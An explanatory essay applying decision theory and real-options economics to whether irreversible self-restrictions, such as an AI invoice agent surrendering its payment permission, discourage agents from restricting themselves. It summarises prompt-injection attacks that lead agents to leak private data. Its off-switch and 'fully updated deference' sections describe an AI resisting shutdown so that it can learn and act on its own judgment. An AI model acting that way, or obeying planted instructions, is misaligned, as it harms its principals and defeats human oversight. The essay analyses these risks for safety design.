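# Whether irreversible self-restriction discourages agents from restricting themselves at all

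## What is a one-way limit, and why might it discourage its own use?

A one-way limit is a restriction that an agent can choose to tighten but cannot itself loosen. An agent is a person, an organisation or an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Tightening a limit removes actions from the set the agent may take, and loosening it restores them. Many agents work on behalf of a principal, such as an employer or the owner of a piece of software, who may set or lift their limits. One-way limits are well established in computer security, and engineers now propose them for AI agents. They also pose a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. An agent that gives something up for good also gives up the chance to change its mind, so it may put the step off, take a smaller one, or never take it.

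Suppose an AI agent reads a small firm's bills, matches them to orders and pays them from the firm's account. Permissions roughly like this already exist. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a "mandate", a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy, how it may pay and within what budget. Now suppose the agent also has a command that gives up its permission to send payments, but no command that restores it. After using the command, the agent can still read bills and draft payments for a person to send, but it can no longer send them itself.

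Software has had one-way limits for years. *pledge(2)*, a manual page for the OpenBSD operating system, describes a call that a running program uses to declare which of about three dozen groups of system functions it will still need. The system blocks the others, and in most cases kills a program that tries to use one. Later calls can shorten the list, but any attempt to lengthen it fails.

How well a one-way limit holds depends largely on what it attaches to. OpenBSD lets a program that has kept the right to execute other programs start one with no pledge in force, unless it set restrictions for the new program beforehand. The invoice agent could escape its limit the same way if it could pass its work to a second agent that still held the payment permission. IETF's *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), a draft internet standard, addresses this for delegated permissions by requiring that when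 one agent derives a digital pass for another, the new pass covers no more than the original.

Giving up an action also differs from agreeing to ask before taking it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on agent design, separates agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, from autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without its user's involvement. Under these definitions, an agent with few tools can have low agency and still run unsupervised all day. Surrendering the payment permission reduces agency, while a rule that the owner must approve each payment reduces autonomy but leaves the action available.

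### Why a designer would want one

An agent cannot free itself from a one-way limit, even if it comes to pursue a bad goal or follow instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, and the agent had the authority to do both.

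*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by the internet company Cloudflare, describes a similar attack on a nightly accounting agent. The agent fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with the firm's ledgers. One ledger entry contains planted text telling it to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent tries to comply but fails, because the surrounding system closed the support channel before releasing the protected report, and the agent cannot reopen it during that task. An instruction in the prompt would have given weaker protection, since the planted text could also persuade the agent to ignore the instruction.

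Asking a person to approve each loosening of a limit is a weak substitute for making the limit one-way. Parkinson and colleagues quote a vendor's figure that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Withholding a credential works whether or not anyone is paying attention. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, which is that nobody can misuse a credential the system never issued, however cleverly the agent reasons, so the protection should hold as agents become more capable. This is true of the withheld credential, but withholding it doesn't stop an agent from finding a different credential or breaking the software that checks them.

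These designs mostly leave the narrowing to an outside policy. One reason to let the agent do some of it is that the agent may be the first to know it no longer needs a permission, and little else is likely to remove it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found plenty of mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them as circumstances change. Silverlock's model lets an agent ask for less than its task permits, but declared events, such as reading protected data, trigger most of the narrowing.

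An agent can be deterred only if it has some choice, and automatic narrowing may not remove that choice altogether. An agent that foresees it will lose a channel by opening a certain file can leave the file until last or never open it. The agent is then reluctant to take the action that triggers the narrowing.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

In the most literal case, nobody can undo the limit. OpenZeppelin's *Ownable*, documentation for a software library used in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), describes how a contract's owner can permanently renounce ownership. After that, nobody can use the functions reserved for the owner. The invoice agent would be in this position if it destroyed the only key to an account.

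More often the agent cannot undo the limit but its principal can. For example, the firm's owner can sign a new mandate that lets the invoice agent pay bills again. Silverlock's scheme gives the principal less power, since a person cannot restore what the active task has lost and has to authorise a new task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a looser scheme, in which the agent's authority shrinks when the evidence for trusting it lapses and can grow again, up to a ceiling the principal has set, when new evidence supports the increase. The agent's own assertion is never enough to increase its authority.

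How final such a limit is for the agent depends on what it expects the owner to do. If the owner approves nearly every request within minutes, the agent loses almost nothing by giving up the permission and has little reason to avoid doing so. For the same reason, the limit gives the owner little protection.

The third possibility is that the agent can undo the limit at a cost. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent's planner, the component that chooses its actions, should be able to give up authority and request it again within bounds the owner sets. Each extension draws on a budget, and repeated requests raise the price. This is not strictly a one-way limit, because the agent can loosen it, but a high enough price has the same effect. Much of what economists call irreversible is of this kind. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the example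 of a machine tool, which a firm cannot turn into something very different without a loss of value that he treats as prohibitive.

### The terms of the argument

The case for reluctance comes from the theory of rational choice, and it needs four ideas from there.

Expected utility is the standard measure of how good a choice is when its outcome is uncertain. It is calculated by assigning each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, multiplying that number by the outcome's probability, and adding the results. Here, saying that an agent "values" something means only that it raises the expected utility the agent uses to choose, whether or not the agent feels anything about it.

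Discounting means valuing a payoff less the later it comes. An agent that discounts steeply will care little about either the permissions it might want back next year or the benefits a limit would bring by then. Impatience alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent will choose to limit itself.

Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, after learning more. Environmental economists developed a version of it in the 1970s for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and called it quasi-option value. According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, quasi-option value is the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment, and it exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn are all present.

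A Markov decision process describes a problem in which an agent acts step by step. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A solution is a rule for choosing an action in every state to maximize the expected total reward, usually discounted. For the invoice agent, the state would record which bills are outstanding, what the agent has found out so far and whether it still holds the payment permission. Surrendering the permission is also an action, but it leads to states in which "send payment" is unavailable and from which the agent cannot return through its own actions. If the owner can restore the permission, the model represents that possibility as a probability, not as an action the agent can choose.

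### The argument

1. Once the agent has tightened the limit, it cannot loosen it.
2. The agent expects to learn something later that bears on whether the limit suits its goals.
3. The agent values being able to act on what it learns.
4. So the agent has a reason to hold back from tightening now, which it would not have if it could loosen the limit again.

Economists call the resulting tendency to delay or shrink an irreversible step the irreversibility effect. Bernanke's model of a firm considering an investment illustrates this. In each period the firm either commits itself permanently or waits. Waiting makes the project more expensive, but the firm may learn in the meantime that the project would have been a mistake. It should commit only when the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the loss the firm would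 then expect from it. For the invoice agent, the mistake would be to give up its ability to make payments on Monday and learn on Tuesday that a supplier will stop deliveries unless it is paid within the hour.

In the model, possible good news does not affect the value of waiting, because a firm that would go ahead anyway gains nothing by waiting to hear it. Bernanke shows that the result holds even for risk-lovers, so it does not depend on a dislike of risk. Premise 2 is about learning, so uncertainty that no one expects to shrink soon gives no reason to wait. An agent that has no idea whether it will ever need the payment permission again still has no reason to delay if it will know no more next month than it does today.

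Premise 2 also doesn't specify where new information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the original argument assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone commits. But committing can also increase or reduce what an agent learns. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024) models an investor who learns more by investing more, for instance because a larger stake in a start-up gives access to its board meetings. An agent that gives up payments might likewise learn how well it manages without them, which is a reason to tighten sooner. Or it might stop seeing payment requests and never find out what it was missing.

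The premises also apply to organisations. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the AI company Anthropic's safety policy, Karnofsky (2026) argues that the less confident a company is that it can state a robustly good commitment, the more it should worry that a rigid one will push it towards the wrong actions.

The conclusion gives the agent a reason to delay restricting itself, but other reasons can outweigh it. How much irreversibility discourages the agent depends on how much it expects to learn, how soon, and what it loses in the meantime, none of which the premises specify. The loss in the meantime is a problem for a designer because the agent may not weigh it as the firm does. Every day the invoice agent keeps its permission, a planted instruction could lead it to misuse that permission. The firm counts this risk as a drawback of waiting. Whether the agent does depends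 on its goals, and an agent that has already gone wrong may not count it at all.

### Later, less or never

People who worry about one-way limits often conflate three predictions. These rest on different assumptions, and some deserve much more concern than others.

The prediction that the agent will tighten later depends not only on the premises but also on the chance to tighten staying open. If the offer is now or never, the agent gains nothing by waiting, although it may still refuse a permanent limit where it would have accepted a reversible one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the theory to companies adopting AI, repeats an older caution that a sequence of decisions contains an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a real decision still to come. The invoice agent meets the last condition if it can surrender its permission at the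 end of the month as easily as today. The delay may be harmless, or it may leave the agent without the limit during the weeks when it would have mattered.

An agent can tighten a limit less only if the limit comes in degrees. For example, it might give up payments above a certain sum and keep the small ones. Bernanke extends his model to such cases by letting the firm invest any amount and later add to its holding but never reduce it. The firm then invests less than the amount that looks best on present information, because it is most likely to regret the last units. Pindyck, in *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, finds that even moderate uncertainty about future demand makes a firm's best capacity much smaller than it would be if the firm could reverse the investment. However, even after a small first step, a holding that can only rise may eventually reach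 the full amount, and so may a limit that can only tighten.

The claim that an agent will never restrict itself is the hardest to support. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that a firm facing an irreversible project should not simply invest once benefits exceed costs, and may do best to wait until they exceed costs by a considerably wider margin. An agent that follows the same logic will never tighten its limits if the benefits of doing so never reach that higher bar, or if its task ends while it is still waiting. The premises alone don't establish that either will happen, and learning tends to reduce the agent's reluctance. Bernanke pictures an investor who keeps an urn of white and black marbles, adds a white one after each favourable observation and a black one after each unfavourable one, and uses the proportion of white marbles to estimate the project's prospects. One more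 marble can shift the estimate noticeably when the urn holds ten, but hardly at all when it holds a thousand. By then the investor has little left to wait for and is more willing to commit.

An agent will keep putting off a one-way limit indefinitely only if what it has already learned keeps becoming irrelevant. That might happen to an agent that gets a new kind of task every week, but probably not to one that pays the same forty suppliers every month.

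## Why would an agent restrict itself at all?

Irreversibility can discourage an agent from tightening a limit on itself only if the agent had some reason to tighten it. The simplest kind of agent has no such reason. It maximizes expected utility, keeps the same goals over time and deals with nobody who reacts to its limits, so it never gains by removing an option, even one it could restore a moment later.

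Suppose an agent can choose from a set of actions A and restricts itself to a smaller set B within A. Let u(x) be the expected utility of action x. Every action in B is also in A, so the highest u(x) in B cannot exceed the highest in A. The two are equal if B still contains a best action, and otherwise the agent loses expected utility. The same reasoning applies to a sequence of choices. Whatever the invoice agent could do after surrendering its payment permission, it could also do by keeping the permission and never using it. Making the surrender reversible removes the possible loss but adds no gain, so the agent is at best indifferent.

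An agent that does not adopt an irreversible limit may have had nothing to gain from any limit. To show that irreversibility deterred the agent, an observer would have to show that it would have accepted a reversible one.

### What removing options does to the value of information

The case for reluctance depends on the agent learning something later. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, an agent never does worse in expectation by getting free information before it chooses. Suppose the invoice agent receives an unusual bill. Paying it is worth +10 if the bill is genuine (probability 0.6) and -12 if it is a fraud (probability 0.4). Not paying is worth 0. Paying at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the agent can first find out whether the bill is genuine, it will pay only if it is, and its expected utility rises to 0.6 × 10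 = 6, so the information is worth 4.8.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz sets out the general proof that learning before choosing never lowers an agent's expected payoff. An agent that chooses now has an expected payoff equal to one action's average across everything it might have learned. An agent that learns first can pick the best action for each possible finding, so its expected payoff is the average of those best payoffs. That average is at least as high as the average for any single action.

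Information is useful only to an agent that can act on it. If the invoice agent has already given up payments, finding out whether a bill is genuine is worth nothing, because the agent will leave it unpaid either way. More generally, Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *Making Information More Valuable* that removing actions can make every possible piece of information at least as valuable as before, whatever the agent believed beforehand, in only two extreme cases. Either the removal doesn't change the best payoff the agent can expect under any belief, or it takes away every action that was uniquely best under some belief, which in effect gives the agent a new problem.

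Removing an option can still make a particular piece of information more valuable. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor who thinks a sprain and a fracture equally likely can leave the patient's hand alone or put it in a cast, and any test result helps her choose. If she can also prescribe gentle exercises, a test that barely shifts her beliefs is useless, because she would prescribe the exercises anyway. Taking the exercises away makes the weak test valuable again, but only because her choice without it is now worse, so she is no better off. For the invoice agent, however, surrendering payments removes the main reason to find out whether doing so was a mistake.

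Good's theorem has exceptions. It assumes, among other things, that the agent maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly, and can learn without changing its options or how much it values them (Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). Schwarz gives an example in which learning changes an option's value. A reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography should turn down a free plot summary of the novel, because it would spoil the book.

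The proof about removing options has similar gaps. It assumes that nobody responds to the agent's limits, that the agent will judge its options later as it does now, and that keeping unused options has no downside. A restriction can benefit the agent when any of these assumptions fails.

### Other people respond to the limit

Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026), in *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting*, describe a shopper who gains from a rigid budget even though she is patient and has no trouble controlling herself. Suppose she will spend exactly $60 a month on restaurant meals. At $10 a meal she buys six, and at $20 she buys three. The restaurant takes in $60 either way, so it gains nothing by raising the price in their model, where an extra meal costs it nothing. If she were determined to have six meals, she would pay more with each increase, up to the point where she would rather go without.

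Flexibility can hurt her even if she plans sensibly. When the things she buys are complements, meaning she values them mainly in combination, she responds to a higher price for one by moving money to it from the others. A monopolist can exploit this, and in the model only her total income limits what it can collect. Burgh and colleagues conclude that she should fix the budget when the markup she avoids is worth more than the flexibility she loses. Her incentive to fix it disappears as the market becomes competitive.

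The buyer doesn't have to fix her budget forever, but she has to stick to it when the seller changes the price. If the seller expects her to give in, the budget no longer protects her.

Forgetting can bring a similar benefit. The owner of a secret cannot let a buyer inspect it before paying, because the buyer would then have it for nothing. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyses a buyer who can commit to forget the secret if no sale follows. The paper's practical candidate for such a buyer is an AI agent running inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that isolates a program and lets outsiders verify what code it runs. In the model, forgetting helps only because the seller sees it and becomes willing to reveal more. A hidden copy would defeat the purpose, so the loss of information has to be permanent here.

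Restricting itself can also help an agent when someone predicts its choice and acts on the prediction. Schwarz imagines a psychologist who foresees which of two boxes you will take and puts a dollar in it. A bystander then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar and is 90% reliable. If you ignore the note, you can expect the dollar. Suppose, though, that you follow causal decision theory, on which an agent weighs only what its choice can bring about. If you read the note, you will follow it, and your expected payoff falls to 90 cents, so you would do better without access to it.

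An agent may also restrict itself because, as Thomas Schelling pointed out, having fewer options can strengthen a bargaining position. For the invoice agent, its own principal's response may matter most. The firm's owner might let it read the records of a second bank account only if it can no longer send money.

### The agent's later choices may be worse

The invoice agent can foresee that one of tomorrow's bills may contain a planted instruction. Suppose keeping the payment permission is worth 5 a day to the firm and a successful attack would cost it 1,000. If the agent shares the firm's goals, it should give up the permission once the daily chance of a successful attack exceeds 0.5%. The one-line proof doesn't apply here because it relies on the assumption that the agent will choose tomorrow by today's standards.

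Economists have mostly studied a more familiar version, in which people give extra weight to immediate payoffs and depart from their own plans. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) treats a deadline as removing the option of doing the task later. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives a stranger example, in which someone who can finish a task in any of three periods, for a varying payoff, may welcome a fixed tax on finishing it. The tax makes a poor early payoff less tempting, which helps her wait for a good one. A person who believes she will stick to her plans never pays to make her own payoffs worse.

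In all these cases, the agent must foresee the problem. An agent that attackers could easily manipulate has no motive to protect itself if it assigns no probability to being manipulated. But an agent can have a motive without expecting an attack. Neth points out that updating probabilities exactly is computationally intractable and that any physical system can malfunction. An agent aware of this will assign some probability to mishandling what it learns. He cites a result that any such probability, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Similar doubts about its later judgment could lead an agent to give up an action.

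This kind of restriction guards against what the agent might do later, so the agent must not be able to lift it later. If a planted instruction can make the agent send a payment, it can also make the agent restore its permission to send payments first. The owner can keep the power to restore that permission, and the restriction can end once the danger has passed.

### Keeping an option open can be costly

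Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, show how an option can do harm even if the agent never takes it. A diner chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian dish, but she knows that a hamburger will tempt her by noon. Gul and Pesendorfer assign a menu A the value

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] - max over y in A of v(y).

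Here u measures how good a meal is when the diner has no other choice, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The gap in v between the most tempting meal and the one she picks is the cost of self-control.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 5. Offered both, she picks the vegetarian dish because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 9, but resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value to her by 5. The menu is therefore worth 5 to her, while a menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 10. If the hamburger's v rises to 8, she picks the hamburger, and the menu is worth 4, the same as one with only the hamburger. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer has v = 0 for every item, so she values a menu by its best item.

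The diner's preferences don't change between morning and noon. In older models, starting with Robert Strotz's in 1955, preferences do change, and an earlier self tries to outwit a later one. Because hers stay the same, Gul and Pesendorfer can say without qualification that she is better off without the hamburger on the menu.

Their formula assumes set betweenness: if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. This implies that only the most tempting item does harm. They acknowledge that temptation might instead accumulate as the menu grows, which would make the combined menu worse than either part. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, criticise the assumption as too restrictive. If temptation does accumulate, an agent with dozens of unused permissions has more reason to give some up than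 the original formula implies.

Options can also be a burden because they take work to manage. Burgh and colleagues add the effort of tracking prices to their model, and for a shopper who finds this tiresome, a fixed budget becomes worthwhile at a smaller threat from monopolists. The invoice agent's permission likewise comes with a key that someone has to guard and logs that someone has to check. Giving up the permission saves that work even if the agent can get it back next month. Temptation is harder to escape with a reversible restriction. If the diner can pay to have a hamburger delivered to the vegetarian restaurant, it is still available and can still tempt her.

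### The agent may care about the limit itself

A designer could also give an agent a goal that refers directly to the limits on what it can do. An agent that only prefers not to send payments can choose not to send them, and gains nothing by losing the ability. It has a reason to give up the permission only if it also places some value on being unable to send them. Giving up the permission reversibly satisfies that goal unless the goal also refers to permanence. This benefit is the easiest to write into a model but explains the least, because the designer has put the conclusion into the agent's goals.

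### Someone else may know better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to maximize a human's utility but is uncertain what she wants. The robot is considering an action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over that value. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

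If the human is rational, she allows the action exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her. Waiting is then never worse for the robot than its best alternative, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of waiting is the expected gain from the good cases or the expected loss from the bad ones, whichever is smaller.

The unusual bill fits this game if the owner can tell whether it is genuine. Paying at once is worth 1.2, because the good cases add 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the bad ones subtract 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. Waiting avoids the bad cases and is worth 6, an advantage of 4.8. These are the same figures as for free information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also draw this parallel, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

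Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whichever kind of bill it is. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 - 0.4 × 0.1 × 12 = 4.92, which is still far better than paying at once. The agent would do better to act on its present guess only if she were wrong more than 44% of the time.

If the agent will later be able to tell genuine bills from frauds by itself, its own choice will then be worth 6 per bill. An agent that has permanently bound itself to the owner will still get 4.92, losing 1.08 on each bill. One that can withdraw its deference will get 4.92 per bill while it is ignorant and 6 afterwards. Permanent deference is therefore worth less than revocable deference unless the owner never errs.

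Even if the agent never becomes a perfect judge of bills, it doesn't need to make its deference permanent. If it expects to be wrong 20% of the time, its own choice is worth only 3.84, so it should go on deferring, which it can also do when its deference is revocable. The one-line proof shows that a consistent agent never gains by giving up the power to withdraw. It would need one of the other reasons to do so, such as distrust of its later judgment or an owner who responds well to the commitment.

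Neth makes a related point about a robot assistant, Rob, that wants to book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between -10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 40.5. If her answer misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. The tolerance is so much lower than 44% because Rob was already 90% sure that she would want the hotel. Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely, but deferring removes the option of booking after she says "no".

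Even an infallible human may lack some of the facts. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the right code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1. If the assistant always asks, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, their expected payoff is 1.75. A permanent promise always to ask would therefore lower their expected payoff by 0.75 each time, even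 though the user makes no mistakes.

### Fully updated deference

The reason to defer weakens as the agent learns. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its true value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and it shrinks along with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if its switch went off at random. For a human who sometimes errs, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that the robot will keep its off-switch only if it is uncertain.

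Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, turns this into an objection to using uncertainty as a safeguard. Suppose an AI system thinks that one of several goals is the right one, and that humans know which. It would rather let them shut it down than pursue a compromise among the goals. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, learn the right goal by watching people, and then pursue that goal itself. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. In the invoice example, it would give up as much as 1.08 per bill to avoid permanent deference and make its own informed choice later.

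Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede something similar in their conclusion. The human is the robot's only source of information in their game, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a dispute between MIRI, the research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

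One reply is that the imagined system has done nothing wrong. If it began by giving some probability to what people really value and then learned correctly, it would stop deferring only when it could serve those values better than people could by switching it off. The fault would be a bad starting point, such as one that gave the true values no probability. Arbital accepts that a system certain to learn the right values would need no off-switch, but answers that nobody knows how to specify a starting point that guarantees this. Neth agrees that specifying one may be as hard as writing down the right goal directly. The reply is right about where the error would lie, but the off-switch was supposed to protect people from that error.

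Others reply that full updating may be a long way off, and that a system that stays uncertain until then is still safer than one that is sure of its goal. This reply is reasonable for a system that cannot yet learn much without its principal, but weaker for one that plans ahead, because the prospect of learning later gives it a motive now. Designers could try to keep the system uncertain artificially, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Arbital adds that a system cannot consistently believe both that human behaviour reveals the right goal and that it can learn nothing by watching humans.

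The dispute leaves deference revocable. An agent that defers only because its principal knows more has no reason to make its deference permanent, and has a reason to avoid doing so if it expects to learn more.

### Which benefits require irreversibility?

In the table below, a limit counts as irreversible if the agent cannot undo it, even if its principal can.

| Source of benefit | Must the limit be irreversible? | What is enough |
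|---|---|---|
| Others respond to the limit | Usually, while their response depends on it | They believe the agent will not or cannot back out |
| Later choices may be worse | Yes, while the danger lasts | The later self cannot lift the limit, or finds it too costly to do so |
| An available option is tempting | Yes, while the temptation lasts | The option is out of reach when the agent chooses |
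| An option takes upkeep or attention | No | The agent sets the option aside and can recover it later |
| The agent cares about the limit itself | Only if its goal refers to permanence | The limit is in force |
| Someone else knows better | No | The agent defers until it can judge better itself |

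## How much does irreversibility raise the bar for tightening?

An example can quantify the agent's reluctance. Suppose being restricted this month is worth +1 to the invoice agent, because no planted instruction can then make it send money. Next month, being restricted will be worth +4 if the firm signs patient suppliers (probability 0.6) and -5 if it signs suppliers who stop deliveries unless someone pays them within the hour (probability 0.4). The agent will know which suppliers it faces at the start of next month, and "next month" can stand for all of its remaining work. Being unrestricted is worth 0 throughout.

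| Plan | This month | Next month, patient suppliers | Next month, impatient suppliers | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tighten | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tighten now for good | 1 | 4 | -5 | 1.4 |
| Wait, then tighten only after good news | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Tighten now, loosen after bad news | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3.4 |

Tightening the limit permanently has a positive expected value, so an agent that had to choose now or never would do it. But waiting is better, because the agent gives up this month's gain of 1 to avoid a 40% chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 2. In this example, irreversibility stops the agent from tightening now, since it would do so if it could later loosen the limit for free.

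Suppose the first month's gain is g instead of 1. Tightening permanently is worth g + 0.4 and waiting is worth 2.4, so the agent tightens now only if g is greater than 2. With a reversible limit, any gain above 0 would be enough, so irreversibility raises the bar from 0 to 2.

Many limits fall between the two extremes. Suppose the agent can lift the limit next month for a fee of k. It will pay only after bad news, so tightening now is worth 3.4 - 0.4k, which beats waiting if k is below 2.5. If k is between 2.5 and 5, the agent would pay to lift a limit that had turned out badly, but the possible fee makes waiting the better choice. If k is above 5, the agent would never pay, so the limit is effectively irreversible.

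The owner's willingness to restore the permission matters in the same way. If the owner would restore it after bad news with probability p, the expected loss falls from 2 to 2 × (1 - p), and the agent tightens now if p is above one half.

### Why only bad news counts

Tightening now is better than waiting only if the first month's gain, which waiting gives up, exceeds 2. That bar is the probability of bad news multiplied by the loss it would bring (0.4 × 5), as in Bernanke's rule for irreversible investment. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect it. If patient suppliers made the limit worth +400 instead of +4, tightening now would be worth 239, but waiting would be worth 240.

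Economists call this the bad news principle. In *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, Maoz (2004) describes the remaining trade-off, in which an investor who waits for good news forgoes the early earnings but pays the cost of investing later, or never. *Investment under Uncertainty*, an experimental study, found that students and professional traders behaved broadly in line with this model.

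Expected value is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do first. The agent waits to adopt the limit worth 239, but it would immediately adopt one worth +1 now and then +1 or -2 with the same probabilities, even though that limit's expected value is only 0.8. The bar for the second limit is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the first month's gain of 1 exceeds it.

Maoz shows that a regulation capping a firm's profits only when they are high can leave its entry threshold unchanged, even though it makes the project less valuable. By the same logic, a bonus for limits that turn out well would not make the invoice agent tighten sooner if the agent could still collect the bonus after waiting. Reducing the loss from 5 to 2 would make it tighten sooner, because the bar would fall to 0.8.

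### What the chance to wait is worth

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, which give different answers here. One is quasi-option value, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced in 1974. The other, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later popularised, is based on financial options. Fisher (1997) examined how the two relate in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, answers that question by asking what waiting is worth to three kinds of decision-maker.

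The first can postpone the decision and expects to learn in the meantime. For the invoice agent in this position, holding off is worth 2.4. The second can postpone but does not expect to learn. It would tighten next month on its present beliefs, so holding off is worth 0.6 × 4 - 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. The third cannot postpone the decision, so holding off is worth 0.

Quasi-option value is the difference between the first two figures, 2.4 - 0.4 = 2.0, and measures the value of learning to an agent that has already decided to hold off. Traeger calls the difference between the second and third figures, here 0.4, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later if the agent learns nothing. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, also find an option value in a model of pollution control with no uncertainty, and interpret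 it as the value of flexibility.

The agent should tighten now only if the net present value of doing so exceeds the sum of these two values. Here 1.4 is less than 2.0 + 0.4, so it waits. Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong decision. If the first month's gain were 1.8, tightening now would be worth 2.2, which is more than the quasi-option value of 2.0 but less than the 2.4 the agent can expect from waiting.

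The Dixit-Pindyck option value is the best the agent can do when it may wait and learn, minus the best it can do when it must choose now or never. Here it is 2.4 - 1.4 = 1.0. Traeger shows that when the net present value is positive and waiting is better than acting now, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus the simple option value minus the net present value, which here is 2.0 + 0.4 - 1.4. When acting now is better, it is zero. If the first month's gain were 3, for instance, the quasi-option value would still be 2.0, but the Dixit-Pindyck value would be 0 because the agent would act now even if it could wait.

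Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An agent that expected to learn nothing would tighten now and get 1.4, so the prospect of learning raises the value of its best plan by only 1.0.

Irreversibility reduces the agent's best result from 3.4 with a reversible limit to 2.4 with a one-way limit. Neither option value measures this loss of 1.0, and the matching figure here is a coincidence. If the first month's gain were 0.5, the Dixit-Pindyck value would rise to 1.5 while the loss would fall to 0.5, so an agent can have a strong reason to wait even when it loses little by waiting.

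Estimates from real decisions vary. The OECD's guidance describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. It also describes a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in an Iowa lake. The compensation they implicitly required for giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the improvement.

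### When the news never stops

In the two-period example, the agent learns everything after a month. If information keeps arriving, the agent has to decide repeatedly whether it has waited long enough. The bar is then usually expressed as a ratio of benefit to cost.

An investment problem shows where such a ratio comes from. In Pindyck (1990), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will change permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of $386. The firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642, which means the expected revenue, worth $1,100 today, must be more than about 1.7 times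 the cost.

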